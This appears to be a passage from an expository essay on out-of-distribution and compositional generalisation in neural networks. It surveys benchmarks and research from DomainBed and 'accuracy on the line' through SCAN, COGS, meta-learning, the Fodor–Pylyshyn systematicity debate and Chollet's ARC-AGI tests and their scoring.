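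Standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution on all ten datasets that Koh and colleagues chose. They selected datasets on which accuracy dropped, so this result does not show that real shifts usually reduce accuracy this much. They also examined shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, but excluded them.

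### Whether special training methods help

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, and they usually reported better results than those of ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these methods with ordinary training under identical conditions, training 45,900 networks on the seven image datasets in their testbed, DomainBed. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on unseen domains, and the best of the eight methods averaged 67.2. The pair tried three procedures for choosing the settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of them.

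The choice of settings mattered a great deal on one dataset, Colored MNIST, whose handwritten digits have colours that serve as a shortcut. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation, a method based on the invariance idea above, scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training scored 52.0. When they chose settings by checking accuracy on the test domain, the two methods scored 70.2 and 58.5. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore do better than ordinary training on the type of problem it was designed for, but only with information that would not be available for a new domain.

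### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On many shifts the points lay very close to a straight line, as in the ImageNetV2 results, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

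| Training distribution | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from another collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

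Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source affected its accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but the two accuracies stayed on the same line. Although accuracy still fell under the shift, the model that did best on the ordinary test usually did best on the shifted one. A developer could therefore use the ordinary test to choose between models, but not to predict the error rate in use, because the size of the fall varied from one shift to another.

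Miller and colleagues reported exceptions. In one, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on the training hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent.

### Where the line fails

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most domain generalisation benchmarks could not have revealed whether models rely on shortcuts. Accuracy on the line, the strong correlation across models between accuracy in and out of distribution, had seemed to suggest that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain accuracy in distribution and lose it out of distribution. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance,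 and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading out-of-distribution datasets they checked still showed the correlation.

The cows and camels example shows why. Shape is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere, and the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of training pictures. If the background matches in 92 per cent of test pictures, the background rule is more accurate than the shape rule in both training and testing, and the line slopes upwards. If it matches in only 85 per cent, the background rule is still more accurate in training but less accurate in the test. The first kind of benchmark therefore contains a shift but still rewards the shortcut. This may also partly explain why special methods gained so little in DomainBed, since removing a shortcut does not help on a test where the shortcut still works.

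Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched each shifted test set for a subset of items on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The correlation across the full set was still strongly positive because the models differed so much on the remaining images. The subset was about a quarter of the test set in a wildlife dataset and only 6 per cent in a dataset of drawings.

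A search for items with a negative correlation might find some by luck, so the study used one group of models to choose the items and another to check the result. The images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the chosen items were not simply the hardest ones. In the wildlife subset, many animals were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures looked more like the training set. This is good evidence that the line can hide failures on recognisable groups of cases, but it doesn't show how common such groups are outside these benchmarks.

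Noisy labels can also reverse the positive relation between accuracy on data like the training set and accuracy on data that differs from it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that on Colored MNIST, the relation was negative among networks that had fitted every wrong training label. It was positive when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones.

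*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tests a more demanding change, in which the new images belong to classes absent from training. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 until they reached 88 to 95 per cent test accuracy, then used labelled examples of the new classes to fit a simple classifier to the networks' internal features. Ordinary in-distribution measures, including accuracy, only weakly predicted which networks would do well on the new classes. Some measures of the features' geometry predicted failures better.

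Accuracy on the line holds only for certain shifts. It holds very well when someone rebuilds a dataset in the same way, but it is little reassurance when a useful cue may stop working.

### Stating what a test varies

All of these tests are called "out-of-distribution", though they differ in what changes and why. Hupkes and colleagues propose five axes for describing a test of generalisation. They designed the scheme for language processing, but most of it applies more widely. The last column of the table gives an example for each axis, using a language model that a developer has fine-tuned on cosmetics reviews and tests on software reviews.

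| Axis | What it records | Possible values | Cosmetics to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers run the test | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness | Practical use |
| Generalisation type | What the model has to cope with | New combinations of parts; new grammatical structures; new tasks; new languages; new domains; loss of a shortcut | New domain |
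| Shift type | Which part of the distribution changes | Covariate; label (meaning concept shift); full; multiple; assumed | Full, since the vocabulary changes and so does the verdict on "it doesn't run" |
| Shift source | Where the difference comes from | Natural differences; an artificial split of natural data; one generated dataset; all data generated | Natural differences |
| Shift locus | Which stages the shift separates | Training and test; fine-tuning and test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; several of these | Fine-tuning and test |

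The locus is easy to overlook. The software reviews are new compared with the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may have included thousands of them. Reporting only that the model "generalised to a new domain" leaves this out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned most of the networks in DomainBed after earlier training on other pictures, so the same issue arises there.

Hupkes and colleagues used the scheme to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. Most involved covariate shift. A growing share fell under "assumed shift", where researchers treat the test as different from the training data without checking. Hupkes and colleagues suspect the main cause is the use of huge training collections, many of them secret.

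### When the training set is most of the web

To call a test out-of-distribution, we need to know the training distribution. This was easy when researchers built both the training and test sets. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, can test whether a network recognises objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. But OpenAI trained its CLIP model on pictures and captions from the web, which probably included many sketches. If CLIP does well on the sketches in PACS, it may have generalised from photographs, or it may have learned from sketches during training.

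With access to the training data, researchers could remove every picture that closely resembles a test sketch, retrain the model and see how far its score falls. The result would depend on what they counted as a close resemblance. If they removed only near copies of the test sketches, the model would still train on other sketches, whereas removing all sketches would set it the much harder task of recognising sketches without having trained on any.

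If the training data are secret, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. They attribute this to leaked test material, but the later tests may also have been harder or covered newer subjects.

Ilievski and colleagues also describe ways to estimate how unfamiliar a test is, such as measuring how far its items lie from the nearest training items in a model's internal representation. For language models, a common substitute is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. Perplexity can be calculated without access to the training data, but it is a rather poor measure of distance from that data. A model that has learned the rules of chess notation well may predict a new game accurately, so low perplexity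 can result from good generalisation as well as from previous exposure.

A third difficulty is that developers can build training data to cover a test they expect. shash42 argues that developers can now optimise for a test distribution if they know only its description. Suppose a company learns that a test will consist of tax law questions with numerical answers. It can pay experts to write thousands of similar questions, have a model generate more, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The company can do all this without seeing any test items, so a search for leaked items would find nothing.

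The essay offers no measurements, but its argument fits the MuSR experiment, in which training on half the puzzles improved accuracy on the other half. The developer has made the training distribution cover the test distribution. The model may handle new tax questions very well and be useful to a tax adviser, but its score is evidence of in-distribution generalisation and gives little indication of how it would do in a field it had not been prepared for.

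shash42 does not think that developers can cover everything this way, because the number of distributions that someone could describe grows combinatorially and people keep wanting new things. The essay also says that models do generalise to many requests outside their training distribution, especially ones that combine familiar distributions. It recommends tests that keep changing unpredictably, and measures of how quickly a model adapts to a new situation. Such tests would have to surprise the developer as well as the model.

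Experiments on people have a similar problem. As Hupkes and colleagues point out, adults have a lifetime of experience that experimenters cannot control, so testing them is more like testing a pretrained model than one trained from scratch. Psychologists sometimes avoid this problem by inventing words and asking people to form the plural or past tense. They can be almost certain that participants have never seen these words before, unless they have taken part in a similar experiment. Psychologists cannot be as sure with a language model, because its training data may include published experiments and the words invented for them.

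## New combinations of familiar parts

Invented words can also test compositional generalisation, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that the learner has met in other combinations. For example, a person who learns that "to dax" means a certain action can follow the instruction "dax twice" straight away, because they know "twice" from other verbs. Compositional generalisation is a form of out-of-distribution generalisation in which only the combinations are new.

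### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability to argue against connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units can explain the mind. They point out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Someone who memorised a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a kind of gap that native speakers never have.

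If the mind builds sentences from reusable parts, systematicity follows. When "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a rule that allows noun phrase, verb, noun phrase covers both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to thought, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think the reverse. They also expect that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should be able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They conclude that mental representations have parts and that a network can at most be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

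They also discuss productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, because nobody lives long enough to show it. The argument from systematicity uses a weaker premise, that abilities come in related groups. It also requires words to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur, which is why idioms are exceptions. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

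### The connectionist replies

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much, because it would also rule out a network that imitates a symbolic computer. Everyone agrees that such a network is possible, and it would be systematic. Chalmers traces the mistake to their main example, a network in which each concept has its own fixed unit. This network represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" identically, because it can only switch on the units for "John", "loves" and "girl" together.

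Other networks spread a concept over many units and represent it differently in different roles. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, one of Chalmers's examples, do this by multiplication. Suppose the network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and the girl by (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Now give the role of lover the numbers (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1), multiply each person's numbers by those of their role to make a two-by-two grid, and add the grids:

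- "John loves the girl" has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).
- "The girl loves John" has the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

The two grids differ, and averaging each row gives the lover's numbers, which are (1, 2) for John in the first grid and (3, 1) for the girl in the second.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a network can be systematic but need not be. Someone could train one to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so they considered any systematicity in a network a lucky accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics replied that a programmer can write a symbolic system with the same gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept this but note that the programmer would have to add a special restriction to create the gap, whereas a symbolic system without one is systematic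 by default. This seems right, but "by default" is weaker than what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted, which was for systematicity to follow as a matter of natural law.

### Four different tests

Tests of compositional generalisation vary several things that are easy to confuse.

| What is new | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | "brown dog", "black cat" | "brown cat" |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 or more |
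| Depth of nesting | "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" | "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" |
| Synonym | Sentences with a familiar word | The same sentences with a word of the same meaning |

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) test new combinations, length and synonyms separately, and add two further tests. One checks whether a model works out the parts of an expression before the whole, as a person does when replacing (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3). The other checks whether a model applies a rule too widely, like a child who writes "goed" for "went". They count this error as a sign that the learner has a rule. Depth of nesting needs a separate test from length because a sentence can grow longer without deeper nesting, for example by listing more animals. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so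 calling a model "compositional" is ambiguous without naming the test.

### How 46 examples can settle 100,000 cases

Suppose a shop sells bicycles with ten options each for the frame, wheels, saddle, gears and colour. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible bicycles. If the price is a sum of separate amounts for the five choices, the rule is additive:

price = g₁(frame) + g₂(wheels) + g₃(saddle) + g₄(gears) + g₅(colour).

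The basic model costs £500. Better wheels alone raise the price to £600, and a better saddle alone raises it to £530, so the learner can work out that a bicycle with both costs £630 without having seen one. Each of the five choices has nine alternatives to the basic option. The basic price and one price for each alternative make 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 examples, and these determine the other 99,954 prices exactly.

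If the shop can set any price for any bicycle, a learner needs all 100,000 examples, because knowing 99,999 prices doesn't determine the last one. In an intermediate case, the shop adds up the prices of the parts but gives discounts for particular pairs of options, such as one saddle with one frame, and the learner needs 856 examples.

The 46 examples are enough only because the learner assumes that the rule is additive. This assumption is an inductive bias. The learner cannot test it with these examples, because some additive rule would fit any prices the shop chose for the 46 bicycles. The learner would need the price of at least one bicycle with two changes to find out that the assumption was wrong.

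Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a much more general version. They consider any rule of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each φ processes one part and C combines the results. For the bicycles, C is addition. Their example is a program that draws two small shapes and lays one over the other. A model that fits the training data perfectly will also be right on every new combination if four conditions hold:

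- The model combines its parts with the same C as the true rule.
- Every option for every part appears somewhere in training.
- The training combinations vary enough to reveal each part fully. If the front shape always covers the same corner of the back one, no amount of data shows what that corner looks like.
- The functions are smooth enough, and the model's parts agree with the true ones at some starting point. Otherwise it could add £50 to every frame and take £50 off every saddle, which is harmless in a sum but not under every C.

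They also trained networks on pictures in which one of the two shapes always had its basic form, much like the 46 bicycles. An ordinary network accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in pictures of the training kind, but on the full range of combinations it did worse than a model that always predicts the average picture. A network with the right C built in accounted for 96 per cent on the training kind and 95 per cent on the full range. The ordinary network did well on the full range when it trained on random combinations, so it could represent the answer, but nothing in the limited set favoured that answer over others.

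The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also assumes that the learner already has C, the right way of combining parts, which for language would mean starting with much of the grammar. It does not show how a learner could acquire C from experience.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English for a learner to translate into actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn followed by a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. The table gives the best result for each way of splitting the commands into training and test sets.

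| Split | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and other commands in full | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and other commands in full | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

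On the random split, training on only 4 per cent of the commands gave about 93 per cent accuracy. Networks did poorly on the length split partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent.

The training set included the action of turning left in many contexts, because it also occurs in commands such as "walk left", but it included the jumping action only as the answer to the single word "jump". Adding 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the others to 38.3 per cent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 per cent. The networks could therefore learn to combine "jump" with other words, but it took dozens of examples. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

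Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" split may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which people know from life outside the experiment. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), recurrent networks that had never seen "jump around right" translated it accurately after learning its words in other combinations, but they still failed when test commands differed in length from training commands.

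### COGS

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to ordinary English. A model reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where the numbers record the positions of the words. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. For another kind of gap, training sentences have at most two levels of nesting and test sentences have 3 to 12.

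Recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences like those in the training set, but 16 to 35 per cent on sentences that tested gaps in that set. Scores on the gaps varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Kim and Linzen trained all these networks from scratch, so the networks were trained on no other English.

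The 21 kinds of gap differ greatly in difficulty. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical kinds, where a familiar word takes a new place, amount to filling fixed templates. The structural kinds require a sentence pattern absent from training. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and models then have to interpret them as subjects. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the logical notation strongly affect the scores, so a model may lose marks for notation even when it has the meaning right. I take the low scores of 2020 as good evidence about small networks trained on one narrow set of sentences, but weak evidence about transformers in general.

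### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2017 that a network might learn to extract rules if it practised on many related tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this idea with a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. In each episode, the network receives a single input containing some example phrases with their translations and a new phrase to translate. Words such as "dax" change meaning between episodes, so the network can do well only by working out their meanings from the examples.

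Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to people recruited online. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. Participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then translated 10 new phrases. They excluded 5 of the 30 recruits for failing attention checks, and dropped answers from stages where a participant had not mastered the examples.

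| | People (25) | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |

These human scores matter because the earlier debate relied mostly on thought experiments. People were largely systematic but far from perfect. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word as one circle, as if no word were an instruction.

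The close match between the two columns is less striking because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make these human-like errors about as often as people did. When they took the network's single best answer each time instead of sampling, the most systematic of ten training runs got everything right.

A version of the method also did well on parts of the older benchmarks. Its error rate on SCAN's "jump" split was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for an ordinary transformer. On the 18 kinds of lexical gap in COGS, its error rate was 0.87 per cent, compared with 6.08 per cent. The ordinary transformer's low error rate there shows that much of the difficulty of COGS in 2020 did not come from lexical gaps themselves. The MLC network got every item wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of structural gap in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a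 new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its phrases are new.

Critics think this concedes too much. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a set of operations that already occurred in training, once they ignored the choice of words and colours. They also reran the published network and found episodes where it was right only 41 to 54 per cent of the time. In the worst of these episodes, it kept confusing a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas report that the method does poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range, which included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times".

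The reuse of operations is a serious objection to any claim that the network discovers new kinds of rule. The low-scoring episodes are harder to interpret because Lake and Baroni's experiment provides human scores for only one set of rules. Both critiques also concern a network that is very small by current standards.

### Prompting a language model

A different approach had already solved the length split, where MLC failed completely. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI model trained on text and code 14 worked examples in its prompt. The examples showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and translate those in order, building on the earlier answers. The model got at least 99 per cent of SCAN right on every split, including length. With prompts that showed reasoning steps but did not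 break up the command, it got 16 per cent.

So the model could apply the rules to long commands when the prompt showed it how to divide the work. But the researchers, who knew SCAN's grammar, supplied the method of division, which corresponds to giving the learner part of C. The comparison with networks that needed thousands of SCAN commands also leaves out the model's pretraining on a vast amount of English and code. That pretraining may have included SCAN itself, since the data had been public for years.

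### Disputes over depth and length

Later tests used longer chains of reasoning. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, and it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. They proposed that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces from their training data instead of applying a general procedure.

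In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school word problems into templates and varied the details. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when the problems had more steps. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small, lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent, often because the model subtracted the five. The original problems had been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training, which would have inflated their original scores and could explain part of the fall with new numbers. Contamination of this kind is a weaker explanation for the errors caused by irrelevant remarks, because a model that understood the problem would have ignored them.

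The best-known dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but none beyond a certain size. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

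Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, but the test still counted models as failing them. Second, the larger Hanoi puzzles need more text than the models were allowed to write. Models did well when they were asked to write a program that prints the solution rather than to list the moves themselves.

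The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those items, but the objection about length is only partly right. At ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen discs would not fit in a limit of 64,000 tokens. But the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs would fit easily, and the models were already failing there.

That failure is still weak evidence that they lacked the rule, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer. If a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it will solve the ten-disc puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend people in a similar way. Hardly anyone can follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which they attribute to limited memory because people often do better with more time or a pencil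 and paper. Anyone who accepts this defence for people should at least consider it for machines. But it does not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make the 31 moves for five discs but failed on a solvable river crossing that takes only 11.

All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier and do not show the limits of 2026 models. Leading models now routinely write and run programs while they work, and a few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. A test that forbids running code measures how reliably a network can carry out a long procedure unaided, while a test that allows it measures whether the model can find the procedure. Both are reasonable to measure, but a model that fails the first kind of test may still pass the second.

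### Whether success answers Fodor and Pylyshyn

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that no score could settle the original dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds with isolated abilities do not exist. If a population's language had exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a lookup table with four entries would reproduce the population's behaviour perfectly. But the table would not explain why everyone has all four sentences and nobody has just three. A rule that allows either name on either side of R would explain this.

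A different possible explanation, based on MLC, is that systematicity comes from a learner's history. A network that is given new word meanings in every episode can keep its loss low only by treating words as interchangeable parts. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also improve through practice at learning and combining words, but say that the training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network handled new combinations of colours and animals after meta-learning. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

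MLC can explain systematicity only if its training reliably produces it. Woydt and colleagues accept that a method that did this would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, but they argue that MLC's training is not that reliable. Its failures on length and on unfamiliar rules support them. A symbolic architecture also leaves something unexplained, namely where its rules come from and why they have no gaps.

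The behavioural question matters more for comparing how well people and machines generalise, and networks have clearly improved on it since 2017. The improvement depends on prior expectations, because a learner that works out 100,000 bicycle prices from 46 examples must already expect the parts to combine in a certain way. The MLC network acquired that expectation from 100,000 practice languages, while the participants already had theirs when they started a task that took them 23 minutes on average.

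## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

Lake and Baroni's network and their human participants reached similar scores after very different preparation. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes preparation into account by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since added two harder versions.

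### Buying skill

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn many other things. We can't conclude the same about a chess program. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its skill came from knowledge and search methods that its engineers had built in, which Chollet calls priors. These were no use outside chess and similar games.

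Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one. With a dense enough store it would play very well, but however many situations were added, it would have no suitable move to copy in a situation that resembled none of them. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

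Chollet's formula therefore divides skill by what went into it. Without the weights for different tasks and different courses of training, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Whoever applies the formula chooses the range of tasks, so a system can be highly intelligent over one range and not over another. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution the training examples do not supply. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples also solves the test cases. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained while learning. If two systems start with 1 unit of priors and reach the same skill on the same task, one after 1 unit of experience and the other after 9, the first is five times as efficient.

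The units are lengths of computer programs, as in Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data, so the formula defines what a test should measure but does not give a way to measure it.

A language model's pretraining counts as experience if we start measuring before it and as priors if we start measuring after it. In both cases, only the part that helps with the task goes in the denominator.

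### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the new situations are.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases from a known distribution | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Whole new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, the only clear case Chollet knew of in 2019 |

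A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game does not generalise, because the search leaves nothing uncertain.

Novelty also depends on whose experience we count. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that a developer who knows the type of question can work out a general solution and write it into the program, so the program shows only the developer's intelligence. The company that uses a description of a tax law test to prepare a model for it is in a similar position, because it anticipated the questions even though they are new to the model.

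### One puzzle and one game

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the output for a final input. In one public puzzle, the inputs have green outlines on a black background, and each output is the same grid with every enclosed black cell turned yellow. The solver has to infer this rule and colour every cell of the final grid correctly. A rule that turned a black cell yellow whenever there was green to its left and right would wrongly fill an outline with a gap at the top. Finding the right rule takes some idea of inside and outside, which the designers count as core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects and space that psychologists attribute to infants.

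ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles require more steps of reasoning. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version.

ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for machines for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on it in 2020, and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computation (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). For comparison, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* reports that 1,729 online workers averaged 64 per cent on a different, public set of puzzles. Machines did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored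 3 per cent in April 2025, against an average of 60 per cent for people.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal. In the public game ls20, the screen shows a maze, and the player can find out which block moves by pressing a few keys. There is a small symbol at the edge of the screen, and another marks a spot in the maze. Moving the block across a certain tile rotates the symbol at the edge. The block can enter the marked spot only once the two symbols match, and the level ends when it does. A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives. Later levels add other ways to change the symbol.

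The solver of a grid puzzle is given the evidence, but a player of the game ls20 has to gather it and also work out what counts as winning. Random key presses win the first level only about once in 355 attempts, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score for ARC-AGI-3 is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is a move that affects the game. Thinking, writing notes and running code inside the model's own system do not count. For each level, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h, which is the median number among the people who completed that level:

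level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent.

The report's printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text gives 115 per cent. A level the agent does not complete scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

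Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | (h / a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.56 | 115% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | – | 0% |

The weighted sum is 1 + 2.3 + 0.75 + 2.56 + 0 = 6.61. The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 6.61 / 15, or 44 per cent. This is below the limit of 10 / 15 for an agent that completes four levels.

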